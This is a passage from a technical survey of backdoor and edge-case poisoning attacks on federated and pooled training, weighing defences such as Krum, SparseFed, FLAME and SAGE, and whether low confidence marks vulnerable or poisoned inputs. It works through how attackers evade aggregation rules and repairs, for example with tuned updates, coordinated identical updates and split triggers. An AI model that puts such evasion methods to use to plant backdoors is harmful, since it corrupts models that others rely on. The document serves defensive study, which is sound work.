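The server then applies the update with the lowest score and discards the rest. Multi-Krum averages several low-scoring updates, usually n − f of them, so it discards fewer updates from honest clients.

Suppose a model had a single weight, and five clients proposed to change it by 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10, the last of them malicious. With f = 1, Krum scores each update by adding its squared distances to its two nearest neighbours, and picks the update with the lowest score. The malicious update scores 7² + 8² = 113 and the updates of 1 and 2 score 2 each, so Krum picks one of those two. If the attacker submits 1.5 instead, its score is 0.5, the lowest, and the server applies the malicious update and discards the honest ones. A real network has millions of weights, so an update can be close to the others overall and still contain the few changes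 that matter for one kind of input.

RFA, short for robust federated aggregation, replaces the average with a geometric median. This is the point v with the smallest weighted sum of distances to the updates:

$$v = \arg\min_{v}\sum_i \alpha_i \lVert u_i - v\rVert$$

An ordinary average minimises squared distances, so an update pulls harder the further away it is, whereas in a geometric median each update pulls with a fixed strength α_i. In the example with an update of 10, the average is 3.2 and the median is 2. An attacker gains little by submitting an extreme update, but keeps its normal share of influence if it submits a moderate one.

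In the last of these methods, weak noise addition, the server adds a small random number to every weight after combining the updates. The noise is "weak" because it is too small to give a formal privacy guarantee, but it may still disrupt a backdoor that depends on finely adjusted weights.

Wang and colleagues tested these defences against edge-case attacks and found that the results depended on how much the attacker controlled. When the attacker could change only its training data, its updates tended to be large, and Krum and Multi-Krum mostly kept them out. On the tweet classifier, however, the attack got past Multi-Krum, and only Krum stopped it. Norm clipping and RFA slowed the attack but didn't stop it, because part of the change got through each time and accumulated. Adding noise weakened the backdoor but also made the model less accurate.

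An attacker who also controlled its local training could keep its update close to the current model while teaching it the wrong label. With careful tuning, this attack passed every defence in the comparison. Krum sometimes made the attack stronger, because whenever it selected the malicious update, the server discarded the honest ones. Wang and colleagues leave open whether a working defence exists.

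Stricter settings weaken the attack but also make the model less accurate. *SparseFed* (Panda, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2021) attacked a CIFAR-10 model through 1 per cent of its clients, using ordinary images as targets. The attack always succeeded with a length limit of 10. A limit of 5 cut its success to 13.6 per cent and left the model 83 per cent accurate, while a limit of 1 cut its success to 1.4 per cent and left the model 69 per cent accurate. Noise strong enough to stop most of the attack lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points. For rare targets, *RoFL* found that a limit loose enough for normal training still let a persistent attacker through.

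### Changing only a few weights at a time

SparseFed, the defence that Panda and colleagues propose, combines clipping with a limit on how many weights can change in a round. Leaving out momentum, which the full version adds to speed up training, a round works as follows:

1. Each selected client trains on its own data and clips its update to length L.
2. The server averages the clipped updates.
3. It adds the average to a store of changes that it has not yet applied.
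4. It applies the k largest changes in the store to the model and removes them from the store. The rest stay there for later rounds.

The CIFAR-10 network has about 6.6 million weights, so with k = 1,000 the server changes roughly one weight in 6,600 each round. Panda and colleagues expect attackers to need changes in different weights from the honest majority. An attacker has to make those changes large to get them into the top k, but clipping limits their size. The defence needs both the top-k selection and the clipping. In a test without clipping, attackers enlarged their updates until their changes filled the top k, and the defence failed completely.

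The server needs only the combined update to find the top k, which is an advantage over Krum. SparseFed could therefore work with secure aggregation if clients can prove they clipped their updates. Panda and colleagues sketch a cryptographic proof for this but don't build one.

They justify the design with a certified radius, an upper limit on how far poisoning can move the final model from the one that clean training would have produced. Distance here means the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' weights. Let r_t be the limit after t rounds, λ_t the learning rate, d the number of weights and ρ the most that attackers can add to the combined update in one round. Let γ be the error from leaving out the smaller changes. Finally, let c limit how much any one entry of the gradient can change when the model moves by one unit. The proof leads to

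$$r_t = \big(1 + \lambda_t\, c\, \min(d, 2k)\big)\, r_{t-1} + \lambda_t(\rho + 2\gamma)$$

The last term is the new damage in each round. The first term grows because earlier damage changes the model, which shifts the updates that honest clients compute from it. A clean run and a poisoned run can each change at most k weights, possibly different ones, so together they change at most 2k. If the server changed every weight, d would replace 2k and the limit would grow much faster.

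The published theorem turns this into a single formula, where Λ is the sum of all the learning rates:

$$R = \Lambda\,\big(1 + c\min(d,2k)\big)^{\Lambda}\,(\rho + 2\gamma)$$

This formula can give too small a value when the learning rate is below one. For a model with one weight, c = 10 and γ = 0, trained for ten rounds at a rate of 0.1, Λ = 1 and the formula gives 11ρ. The recursion is r_t = 2r_{t−1} + 0.1ρ, which reaches about 102ρ after ten rounds, and a poisoned run whose gradient is −10 times the weight actually drifts that far.

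The recursion gives limits too large to be useful. Panda and colleagues derive c = 1/4 for a single-layer network. With that value, k = 1,000 and a learning rate of 0.1, the limit grows by a factor of 51 in every round, and their CIFAR-10 training lasts 2,400 rounds. Without the restriction to k weights, the factor would be about 164,000. This difference shows why changing fewer weights might help, but it guarantees nothing about a particular model. Even a small radius would not by itself guarantee that an input keeps its label.

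The experimental results are better evidence. Panda and colleagues let attackers control 2 per cent of the clients, or nearly 3 per cent for FEMNIST, and send identical updates. The attackers wanted sevens read as ones on FEMNIST, and 500 test images given random wrong labels on each of the other image datasets. With clipping alone, the attack succeeded every time on CIFAR-10. With SparseFed, it succeeded 4.6 per cent of the time, and the final model was less than half as far from the clean one as with clipping alone. The attack's success rate under SparseFed was 23 per cent on CIFAR-100 and under 3 per cent on both FEMNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images.

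Some of the figures in the paper conflict. An appendix reports a 25.6 per cent success rate against SparseFed on CIFAR-10, with the same share of attackers. According to the introduction, the defence lowers accuracy by at most one percentage point, but in the CIFAR-10 results accuracy drops from 90.0 to 79.8 per cent at k = 1,000 and to 87.0 per cent at k = 50,000.

All of these targets were also ordinary, so honest clients' training worked against the attack. The paper's one test on a rare target used the sentence "people in Athens are rude" in a word predictor. The backdoor took hold slightly faster with SparseFed than with clipping alone, but faded faster once the attackers left. Panda and colleagues attribute the faster start to not having tuned k for this network.

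Another reason could be that SparseFed stores the changes it does not apply. A change too small for the top k stays in the store, and further malicious updates add to it if honest clients never push that weight the other way. If each attack adds 0.02 to a weight's stored change and the cutoff for the top k is 0.1, the server applies the change after five attacks. For an ordinary target, honest updates would cancel some of the stored amount. SparseFed may therefore delay an attack on a rare input more than prevent it.

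### Later defences against edge-case attacks

The benchmark by Dao and colleagues makes it possible to compare defences on rare targets under the same conditions. Attackers controlled 10 per cent of the clients in every test. Besides the older rules, the benchmark includes several methods that try to recognise a backdoor's effects:

- FLAME groups the updates by similarity and discards those outside the main group. DeepSight also groups them, after a closer inspection of what each client's model has learned.
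- BackdoorIndicator plants a harmless extra task in the shared model, using unrelated images, and checks how each returned model performs on it.
- Robust learning rate (RLR) compares, for each weight, how many clients want to raise it and how many want to lower it. Where too few agree, the server moves the weight in the opposite direction.

The success rates below are percentages averaged over the last 30 rounds of the attack. Accuracy comes from separate training runs without attackers, and a dash means the benchmark gives no figure.

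| Defence | Edge-case success, CIFAR-10 | Edge-case success, FEMNIST | Accuracy, FEMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.6 | 91.6 | 74.8 |
| Norm clipping | 46.8 | 93.8 | 73.3 |
| Geometric median (RFA) | 54.0 | 96.5 | 68.9 |
| Krum | 32.5 | 96.5 | 68.2 |
| Multi-Krum | 35.4 | – | 72.5 |
| FLAME | 58.0 | – | 72.6 |
| DeepSight | 49.7 | – | 73.7 |
| BackdoorIndicator | 24.4 | – | 61.3 |
| Robust learning rate | 2.8 | 0.0 | 27.9 |

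Norm clipping made almost no difference, as one would expect when malicious updates are of normal length. Krum's results on FEMNIST were more surprising, because it cut the success rate of a fixed-patch attack to 0.2 per cent but let the edge-case attack succeed 96.5 per cent of the time. Testing Krum only on patches would have wrongly suggested that it solved the problem.

Multi-Krum's performance differed between datasets in a similar way. Dao and colleagues gave the server the exact number of malicious updates in each round, which a real server would not have. Multi-Krum then identified 83.5 per cent of the edge-case attackers' updates on CIFAR-10, but only 2.1 per cent on FEMNIST. Discarding the same number of clients at random on FEMNIST would have caught about 10 per cent, so the malicious updates apparently looked more typical than the honest ones. For Multi-Krum on CIFAR-10, the paper's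 text puts the attack's success rate below 20 per cent, but its table gives 35.4 per cent.

This seems to contradict the earlier finding that Krum and Multi-Krum mostly stop an attacker who changes only their training data. The proportion of poisoned data may explain the difference. In the benchmark, attackers mislabelled under a third of each training batch, and Dao and colleagues note that light poisoning produces updates that differ only subtly from honest ones. Wang and colleagues had also found that the mixture of rare and ordinary examples affects how large an update is, and an attacker can choose this mixture without changing the training software.

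BackdoorIndicator looks better in the table than it was. It flagged 99.2 per cent of the malicious updates on CIFAR-10, but only 13.6 per cent of the updates it flagged were malicious. With ten attackers among 100 clients and ten clients per round, if a rule had flagged every update in the rounds with an attacker, about 15 per cent of the flagged updates would have been malicious. On FEMNIST, BackdoorIndicator flagged 99.1 per cent of updates in rounds with no attacker. The attack's low success rate against it may mean only that it blocked nearly all training.

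Robust learning rate has the lowest averages, but on CIFAR-10 the edge-case attack still reached 100 per cent success at some point and stayed above 50 per cent for 133 rounds after the attackers left. On FEMNIST the attack never succeeded, but a model trained with this defence was only 27.9 per cent accurate even without an attack. No method in the table both stopped the attack and kept the model accurate.

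FLIP and FL-WBC are defences that run on the clients instead of the server. In FLIP, clients try to reconstruct likely triggers and then train the model to give the correct label when those triggers are present, but an edge-case attack may have no trigger to reconstruct. In FL-WBC, clients disturb the weights in which an attack's effects would otherwise persist. This method doesn't require a trigger, so it should suit edge cases better. Dao and colleagues describe both methods but leave them out of their edge-case comparison.

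CLIP-Fed (Gai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) draws on knowledge from outside the clients by using CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. The server first groups the clients' updates and discards suspicious ones, much as FLAME does. It then generates training images from descriptions such as "a small airplane beneath a cloudy sky" and uses them to adjust the shared model so that its features and predictions agree more closely with CLIP's.

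None of the four attacks that Gai and colleagues tested was an edge-case attack. Their approach is still promising for rare inputs because it could supply the correctly labelled examples that honest clients lack. CLIP may well recognise a Southwest plane as a plane, but this would help only if the generated pictures included something similar. An outside model like CLIP would also be less useful for specialised data such as industrial faults.

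The next table shows why success rates from different studies cannot be ranked. All figures are percentages on CIFAR-10. The value without the defence comes first, except that SparseFed's first success rate is for clipping alone. The first FLAME row comes from Gai and colleagues and the second from Dao and colleagues.

| Defence | Target | Attacker's share of clients | Attack success | Accuracy |
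|---|---|---|---|---|
| SparseFed | Ordinary images, random wrong labels | 2% | 100 → 4.6 | 90.0 → 79.8 |
| CLIP-Fed | Images with a patch | Under half | 96.1 → 2.8 | 78.9 → 81.5 |
| FLAME | Images with a patch | Under half | 96.1 → 3.6 | 78.9 → 70.8 |
| FLAME | Images with a patch | 10% | 58.2 → 84.2 | – |

FLAME almost eliminated a patch attack in one study, but in the other the attack succeeded more often with FLAME than with no defence. The success rates without a defence also differ by 38 percentage points, so the studies must differ in more than how they set up FLAME. None of the four rows concerns a rare target.

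### Cleaning the data before training

A company that trains on pooled data can inspect the examples, which a federated server can't. This should help against edge-case attacks, since anyone who looks at a photograph of a plane labelled "truck" can see the mistake. But a few such photographs are hard to find among 50,000. Attacks that leave the labels correct are even harder to spot. Han and colleagues cite a test in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86 per cent of images that attackers had subtly altered.

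SAGE, their cleaning method, starts from a few examples that an expert has checked. For CIFAR-10 the standard set has 22, made up of two clean images from each of the ten classes and two confirmed poisons. A separate network, trained on CIFAR-100, turns every image into a list of features z. The method then compares each unchecked image i with the checked images j by cosine similarity and computes a score:

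$$\hat g_i = \frac{\sum_j e^{\tau\,\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j)}\, g_j}{\sum_j e^{\tau\,\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j)}}$$

Here g_j is 1 for a confirmed poison and 0 for a clean image, and τ controls how much weight the closest matches get. SAGE removes an image if its score is at least 0.5. It fits no parameters to the 22 examples, which are far too few to train a classifier.

Han and colleagues first tested SAGE against three attacks, each aimed at a single image and using 500 altered training images with correct labels. SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 on average and kept the attacks' success rate at or below 5 per cent. It removed under 2 per cent of the CIFAR-10 training set, though a third to a half of the images it removed were clean. Accuracy fell by as much as 5 percentage points when the final model was trained from scratch.

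The method did less well against backdoors with a trigger. The success rate of attacks based on *Wicked Oddities*, which put the trigger on isolated images, fell from about 90 per cent to between 27 and 46 per cent, with almost no loss of accuracy. The checked clean images also had to cover all the classes evenly. SAGE removed about 200 clean images when they did, but between 1,500 and 2,200 when the checked images were selected at random.

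These results don't apply to mislabelled edge cases. SAGE compares images without using their class labels, which works when the attacker has altered the pixels. In the Southwest attack, the images are unaltered and only the labels are wrong. If an expert confirmed two of the mislabelled planes as poisons, SAGE would also give high scores to other Southwest planes, including any with correct labels. Removing the correctly labelled planes would remove the examples that counteract the attack.

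A method that compares each image with its label would suit this attack better. Deep k-NN, one of Han and colleagues' comparison methods, removes an image if its label differs from the most common label among its nearest neighbours. They set the number of neighbours to the size of a class, which is 5,000 for CIFAR-10. If the features placed the 784 mislabelled Southwest images among the other planes, the correctly labelled planes would outnumber them. The features would have to come from a network that had not trained on the poisoned data, because such training may move the mislabelled planes' features towards those of the trucks. Han and colleagues, however, see no advantage in Deep k-NN when attackers can change labels.

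### Guarantees from voting

Other methods for pooled data give a mathematical guarantee. The defender splits the training set into separate parts, trains one model on each, and classifies every input by a vote among the models. According to Panda and colleagues, the version proposed by Levine and Feizi (2021) assigns examples to parts with a hash function, a fixed calculation that always puts the same example in the same part.

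Since each example is in only one part, a poisoned example can affect only one model. At worst, that model switches its vote from the leading class to the runner-up, which narrows the gap between them by two. If the leading class has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, the prediction is safe from about

$$\frac{n_1 - n_2}{2}$$

poisoned examples, whatever they contain. Suppose there are 50 models. If the vote is 48 to 1, the leading class still wins by 25 to 24 after 23 poisoned examples. If the vote is 24 to 20, two poisoned examples are enough for a tie. The guarantee is therefore weakest where the models disagree most.

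Rare inputs are likely to produce close votes. If a training set has ten correct examples of an unusual way of writing a digit, at most ten of the 50 models are trained on any of them, and the rest can classify such a digit only by its resemblance to ordinary ones. But a Southwest plane may still get nearly all the votes for "plane" because it looks so much like other planes.

Even a unanimous vote among 50 models can guarantee protection against at most 25 poisoned examples, and the Southwest attack used 784. Covering that many would take more than 1,500 models, each trained on about 32 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. Such models would be so inaccurate that they would rarely agree.

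In federated learning, one malicious client can supply any number of poisoned examples, so the guarantee has to count clients. A federated version trains models on random groups of clients and takes a vote. Panda and colleagues point out that this can give a guarantee only if more than half of the possible groups contain no attacker. With n clients, m attackers and groups of size k, the condition is

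$$\binom{n}{k} < 2\binom{n-m}{k}$$

If each group contains 1 per cent of the clients, the chance that a group has none of the m attackers is about 0.99^m, which falls below one half at 69 attackers. This threshold hardly depends on the total number of clients, so 69 attackers are 0.7 per cent of 10,000 clients but only 0.0007 per cent of ten million. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider up to 0.01 per cent realistic for model poisoning, which would be 1,000 attackers among ten million clients. Smaller groups would tolerate more attackers, but each group would have to train a whole model on fewer people's data.

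### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

An attacker who knows how a defence works can design an attack to evade it, so testing the defence against a standard attack can make it look stronger than it is. In the example with five clients, Krum rejected the attacker's update of 10 but selected one of 1.5. To choose that smaller value, the attacker needed only a rough idea of what the honest clients would send.

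Coordination between attackers can have a similar effect. Bulyan is a defence that repeatedly applies Krum and then discards the most extreme values for each weight. In experiments by Panda and colleagues, it held the success rate of an attack on CIFAR-10 to 10 per cent when 1 per cent of the clients attacked independently. When 2 per cent attacked together and sent identical updates, the success rate was 36 per cent. Part of the increase must come from the larger number of attackers. But the distance between identical updates is zero, which lowers their Krum scores, so the coordination probably helped too.

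SparseFed also did well in a harder test, in which Panda and colleagues gave the attackers the exact list of weights that the server was about to change. No real attacker would have this list, and even with it the attack improved only negligibly. But these attackers concentrated on weights that honest clients were already changing. A rare target might allow a slower attack through weights that honest clients leave alone, because the server stores small changes for later.

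Attackers could also adapt to SAGE by making their images less similar to the confirmed poisons or more similar to the clean examples. Han and colleagues argue that this would be difficult, partly because SAGE's features come from a network trained on a different dataset.

Small variations on a known attack can also help it survive a repair. Lian and colleagues repaired models with Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs a trigger so that the defender can train the model to ignore it. They compared a backdoor whose attackers all used the complete trigger with one whose attackers each used a different piece of it, placed in a corner of the image. After the repair, the second backdoor's success rate was 23 percentage points higher. The models trained on pieces often responded to a single piece, so testing a repaired model only with the complete trigger could miss part of the backdoor.

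In an edge-case attack, the attacker can also adapt by choosing a different target. A server that uses generated pictures or checked examples protects the kinds of input they cover, so an attacker who knows which kinds those are can look for one that is missing. A fair test would therefore let the attacker choose the rare input after the defender has settled on a defence. The edge-case tests of Wang and colleagues and of Dao and colleagues instead use targets chosen in advance.

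## Whether low confidence identifies vulnerable or poisoned inputs

Defenders have to guess which inputs an attacker could get the model to misclassify. Confidence is an obvious starting point because every classifier already computes it. Researchers have also used confidence after training to find examples or clients that an attacker has already corrupted. These uses need separate evidence because a successful attack can change the model's confidence. A clean model's low confidence on a photograph might help an attacker, but the poisoned model may be highly confident in the wrong label.

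### Uncertain inputs and rare inputs

A model can have low confidence because an input is ambiguous or because the training data contain little like it. Yuksekgonul, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Confidence*, separate these cases by giving each input a second score, its atypicality:

$$a(x) = -\max_y \log P(x \mid y)$$

Here P(x | y) is the density of x among inputs of class y. A picture is atypical if it is unusual even for the class it fits best. The researchers estimate the densities much as Wang and colleagues did for handwritten digits.

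Combining density with confidence gives four cases. The example pictures below come from Yuksekgonul and colleagues, and an attacker's prospects follow from the earlier arithmetic on margins and honest examples.

| | High confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Common kind of input | A typical golden retriever. The margin is wide and honest data are plentiful, so an attack should fail. | A picture that could be a hog or a comic book. The margin is thin, but honest data can restore it. |
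| Rare kind of input | A toy hog. The margin is wide, but few honest examples support it. | An origami hog. The margin is thin and honest examples are scarce, so an attack should be easiest. |

An attacker who selected inputs only by low confidence would be as likely to choose the ambiguous comic-book hog as the origami one, even though honest data would counteract a wrong label on the comic-book hog. They would also pass over the toy hog, even though few honest examples would counteract a wrong label on it.

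Yuksekgonul and colleagues sorted the predictions of several image and text classifiers by confidence and by how atypical the input was. Among predictions with similar confidence, the model was right less often on the atypical inputs. They prove a version of this for logistic regression, a simple classifier that multiplies each input value by a learned coefficient and adds up the results. An error in a coefficient has a larger effect when the input value is large, so the model's overconfidence grows with distance from the centre of the data. A confidence of 0.9 is therefore weaker evidence of a correct answer on a rare input than on a common one. They did not study poisoning, so their results don't establish which of these inputs an attacker could cause the model to misclassify.

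### Confident predictions on unfamiliar inputs

Confidence can stay high even where a model has no relevant data at all. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove this for most networks with ReLU activations. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Take an input x and multiply all its values by a growing factor α. The scaled input eventually enters a region that it never leaves, and from then on the margin between classes k and l is

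$$z_k - z_l = \alpha\,(v_k - v_l)\cdot x + (a_k - a_l)$$

where the vectors v and the constants a belong to that region. If class k has the largest value of v · x, its margin over every other class grows in proportion to α, and its confidence approaches one.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to photographs, because pixel values have a maximum. Hein and colleagues therefore scaled up images of random noise until the network was 99.9 per cent confident, then cut the pixel values back to the permitted range. Their CIFAR-10 network was still more than 95 per cent confident on 99.9 per cent of these images.

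The researchers also tested the network on images that had not been altered to raise its confidence. In the table, the threshold is the confidence that 95 per cent of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images reach. The last column gives the network's average confidence after training that penalised it for being confident on noise.

| Test images | Average confidence | Share above the threshold | Average confidence after noise training |
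|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.949 | 95.0% | 0.948 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.764 | 71.5% | 0.764 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.800 | 78.3% | 0.263 |
| Smoothed random noise | 0.825 | 81.8% | 0.100 |

Confidence was lower on unfamiliar images, so it carries some information about rarity, but it would be a poor way to search for rare images. Suppose ten images like those in CIFAR-100 were hidden among 10,000 ordinary ones. A defender who inspected every image below the threshold would find about three of the ten, along with 500 ordinary images.

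Noise training almost eliminated confident predictions on noise and greatly reduced those on house numbers, but it did not change those on CIFAR-100. Edge-case inputs are also natural pictures, so the CIFAR-100 result is probably the best indication of how noise training would affect them. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) later proposed adding an extra class whose score outgrows the others far from the training data. This guarantees that confidence in the original classes cannot become arbitrarily high there. But a photograph of a Southwest plane is close to photographs of other planes, so the guarantee is of little use for it.

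The figures in the table are good evidence that a model can be confident without honest data to support it, but they don't measure its confidence on Southwest planes. Unlike the unfamiliar images in the table, a Southwest plane has a correct CIFAR-10 label.

### Whether edge-case inputs have low confidence

The description of edge cases as inputs that a model classifies correctly but with low confidence does not come from the paper that introduced the attack. Wang and colleagues call their targets "seemingly easy" inputs. In their main text, they estimate density for the handwritten digits but give no confidence figures for any of the five tasks. Filling this gap would take little compute, since it would only require running the 245 Southwest photographs through a clean CIFAR-10 model.

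In one experiment, the server added random noise to the model's weights, and accuracy fell further on Southwest planes than on ordinary planes. This may be because the model's margins on Southwest planes were small, since a small disturbance is enough to change a close prediction. However, an attacker was training the same model to label Southwest planes as trucks, which could itself have narrowed the margins.

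Xu and colleagues consider a property closer to low confidence. They expect an image whose predicted class keeps changing during clean training to lie near a boundary between classes, and so to be easier to poison. They also suggest that methods for detecting unusual inputs might find easily poisoned images, but leave this for later work.

### Which images were easier to poison

To test the idea about changing predictions, Xu and colleagues trained clean CIFAR-10 models from 100 random starting points for 40 epochs, or passes through the data. For each test image x with correct class y, they computed the share of these 4,000 checks at which the model was right:

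$$\text{EPA} = \frac{1}{MN}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{f_{m,n}(x)=y\}$$

M is the number of training runs, N the number of epochs and f_{m,n} the model from run m after epoch n. EPA (ergodic prediction accuracy) measures how reliably training produces the right answer, while confidence measures how strongly one finished model favours its answer.

The researchers then attacked the 50 images with the highest EPA and the 50 with the lowest in each class. For planes, the attacks succeeded 47.3 per cent of the time on the high-EPA images and 93.8 per cent on the low-EPA ones. But some of the low-EPA images are poor examples of edge cases. One picture of a car had an EPA of 0.0275, meaning clean models classified it correctly in only about 110 of 4,000 checks, so an attacker who gets it misclassified usually hasn't changed a correct prediction.

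A smaller comparison avoids this problem. Xu and colleagues took planes with the highest EPA and compared them with planes that had a lower EPA but a final confidence above 0.98. They tried to get each one classified as a bird:

| Images of planes | Average EPA | Average final confidence | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| High EPA | 0.9955 | 0.9985 | 46.8% |
| Lower EPA | 0.9249 | 0.9999 | 90.5% |

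The images with higher final confidence were almost twice as easy to poison, even though their margins in the finished model were larger. An image with confidence 0.9999 has a margin of at least ln 9,999, or about 9.2, over every other class, compared with about 6.5 for one with confidence 0.9985. An EPA of 0.9249 means that the model was wrong in about three of the 40 epochs. If those mistakes came early, the model learned these images slightly late, and perhaps from fewer helpful examples.

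Every image in the lower-EPA group had very high confidence by design, so the comparison suggests only that small confidence differences near 1 are uninformative. It doesn't test whether an image with confidence 0.45 is easier to poison than one with 0.98.

Confidence identified vulnerable inputs better when the attacker could influence only the last layer. In transfer-learning tests, Xu and colleagues kept a network's features fixed and trained only the last layer, which turns them into logits. They calculated EPA from the probability given to the correct class, averaged over training, and chose only images that every clean run classified correctly at the end. One attack succeeded on 1.2 per cent of the images with high EPA and 28.4 per cent of those with low EPA. A stronger attack succeeded on 49.8 per cent of the high-EPA images and 94.7 per cent of the low-EPA ones.

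Here too, clean models gave the attacker's class a higher average probability on the images where the attack later succeeded. For the weaker attack, the average was 0.142 where it succeeded and 0.012 where it failed. For the stronger attack, the figures were 0.043 and 0.001. This makes sense because, with fixed features, a training example can move a logit only through the last layer, so the margin is a closer guide to how far the weights must change than it is when the whole network is trainable.

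Even EPA is a weak predictor outside the extremes. When Xu and colleagues chose 200 plane images at random, EPA's correlation with the success of their main attack was only −0.144, which accounts for about 2 per cent of the variation. For another attack it was −0.511, or about 26 per cent. On TinyImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes, the relationship sometimes reversed. In one test, the main attack succeeded on 65.6 per cent of the high-EPA images and 25 per cent of the low-EPA ones. Xu and colleagues attribute this to underfitting, since each class has only 500 training images. Edge cases also have scarce data by definition, so EPA may be unreliable for finding them.

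The poisoning distance, the smallest step in the weights that changes the target's label, was also an inconsistent indicator of vulnerability. For each correct class, Xu and colleagues compared the wrong class that was easiest to induce with the one that was hardest. The easier one had the shorter average distance for eight of the ten classes, but the longer one for cats and horses.

These were all clean-label attacks, so the results may not carry over to mislabelled examples. The study also did not measure density. Some of the images that models learned late may be rare, and others may only be blurred or ambiguous.

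### Matching targets on density and confidence

A direct test would compare targets that differ in only one of these respects. Researchers would use one training set and one kind of network, and collect many kinds of held-out input that a clean model classifies correctly. They would record the clean model's confidence in each input and use a separate network to count similar training images, so that the density estimate doesn't depend on the model under attack.

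Researchers could then pair kinds of input that are equally common but differ in the model's confidence, and form other pairs with equal confidence but different density. Every attack would use the same number of mislabelled examples, the same training schedule and a comparable wrong label, such as always using the clean model's second choice. They could also vary density without changing the target by removing some clean images of a given kind from the training set. This might lower the model's confidence, so they would have to measure it again and match the pairs afterwards.

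In the simplified calculation, the initial margin affects how long an attack takes but not whether it eventually succeeds. Researchers who stop training early might therefore find a large effect of confidence that would disappear with longer training. They should report the number of poisoned examples and training steps needed to reach, say, 50 per cent success.

The experiment would also need many kinds of input, because 200 photographs of Southwest planes are all one kind. Each group would need about 90 independent targets to detect a difference between success rates of 50 and 70 per cent by the usual statistical standards. Wang and colleagues used five kinds of rare input, each on a different task.

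Existing studies have done parts of this test. In *RoFL*, Lycklama and colleagues compared rare targets with ordinary ones but did not match them on confidence. Xu and colleagues used equal budgets and compared images with similar confidence, but did not measure density or let the attacker change labels. Neither study can separate the effects of density and confidence, so the claim that low confidence makes rare inputs vulnerable is still a plausible guess.

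### High confidence in poisoned examples

Evidence from trigger-based attacks suggests that poisoned models are unusually confident on poisoned inputs. In *Confidence Matters*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2022) measured how confident poisoned models were on their own training images. In their CIFAR-10 example, which used a small patch as the trigger, average confidence was 0.95 on the poisoned images and 0.92 on clean images from the attacker's class when the attack succeeded 85 per cent of the time. They found the same tendency with five attacks that used different triggers.

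A trigger pushes the model toward high confidence. Peng, Xiong and colleagues (2022) point out in *Label-Smoothed Backdoor Attack* that an image with a trigger looks almost the same as the clean image but has a different label. To fit both labels, the model has to rely heavily on the trigger, which then overrides everything else in the image during both training and testing.

Wang, Yao and colleagues also offer a supporting theorem, but it compares the loss on each poisoned example before and after poisoning. It does not compare poisoned examples with clean ones in the final model, so the evidence for their main observation comes from the experiments.

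A gap of 0.03 in average confidence is too small to identify individual images, so their detector, DTInspector, uses confidence only to sort them. For each class, it works as follows:

1. It takes the 50 training images with the highest confidence and the 50 with the lowest.
2. It searches for a small patch that makes the model change its prediction on most of the high-confidence images.
3. It puts the same patch on the low-confidence images and counts how many predictions change.

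In a clean class, the patch has to disrupt ordinary features, so it usually works on both high- and low-confidence images. In the attacker's class, many of the high-confidence images contain the trigger, and covering part of the trigger is enough to change their predicted labels. The same patch has little effect on low-confidence images without a trigger. DTInspector therefore flags a possible attack if the patch changes an unusually low share of predictions on one class's low-confidence images.

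The detector was correct for 16 of 17 combinations of attack and dataset. A simpler method that directly compared the features of high- and low-confidence images wrongly flagged the clean models for CIFAR-10 and a traffic-sign dataset. This is further evidence that a difference in confidence alone is not enough to identify a poisoned model.

On CIFAR-10, DTInspector detected a patch attack that poisoned 35 training images (0.07 per cent of the set) but missed one that poisoned 30 (0.06 per cent). The smaller attack still succeeded 66.4 per cent of the time. One likely reason DTInspector missed it is that 30 poisoned images can fill at most 60 per cent of the high-confidence group.

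These experiments all concern triggers, so it is uncertain how the detector would perform on Southwest planes. The airline's colours might act somewhat like a trigger, and a patch over the tail might change the prediction from "truck" back to "plane". But the photographs vary in angle and background, and most of each image looks like a plane. The poisoned model could learn to predict "truck" without becoming more confident about these images than about real trucks.

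### Low confidence in malicious clients

A federated defence from 2024 makes the opposite assumption about confidence. Li, Papageorgiou and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Malicious Attacks in Federated Learning via Confidence-aware Defense*, expect an attack to make a client's model less certain. Each client sends the server its model and a score averaged over its own training examples. The score for one example is

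$$\sigma = \exp\left(-W\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\max\left(-\tfrac{2}{e},\, \tfrac{\ell-\ln C}{\lambda}\right)\right)\right)$$

where ℓ is the example's loss, C the number of classes, λ an adjustable constant and W the Lambert function, which gives the number w for which we^w equals its input. The score is 1 when ℓ = ln C, the loss from giving every class equal probability. A lower loss gives a higher score.

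Li and colleagues call this score confidence, but it measures how well the model fits the labels in the client's data. A model that confidently predicts "plane" gets a low score if the label is "truck", because its loss is large.

The server rescales the clients' scores to run from 0 to 1, divides the clients into a high-scoring and a low-scoring group, and discards the low-scoring group. Unless all the scores are equal, this removes at least one client, even if every client is honest.

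In simulations with 50 clients, the defence greatly reduced the damage from some attacks on overall accuracy. When half the clients sent malicious updates designed to stay within the spread of honest ones, a CIFAR-10 model reached 64.0 per cent accuracy with the defence and 19.0 per cent with plain averaging. When half the clients shuffled their labels at random, the figures were 64.3 and 62.9 per cent, so the defence added little. Even with three quarters of the clients malicious, the defence kept accuracy near 57 per cent in all four attacks.

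None of those attacks targeted a rare input or planted a backdoor. Random labels contain no rule to learn, so a client that shuffles its labels tends to have a high loss. An edge-case attacker follows a simple rule, such as labeling every Southwest plane "truck", so its model can fit those labels closely by the end of local training. Its score may then be as high as an honest client's. A malicious client could also report a false score, since the server doesn't have the data to check it.

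The two papers' assumptions conflict less than they appear to, because they studied different attacks. Wang, Yao and colleagues studied consistent wrong labels attached to a conspicuous pattern, while Li and colleagues studied shuffled labels and damaging updates. Edge-case poison also has consistent labels, so the low-score assumption fits it poorly, but it may lack a pattern strong enough to produce unusually high confidence.

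### Backdoors with moderate confidence

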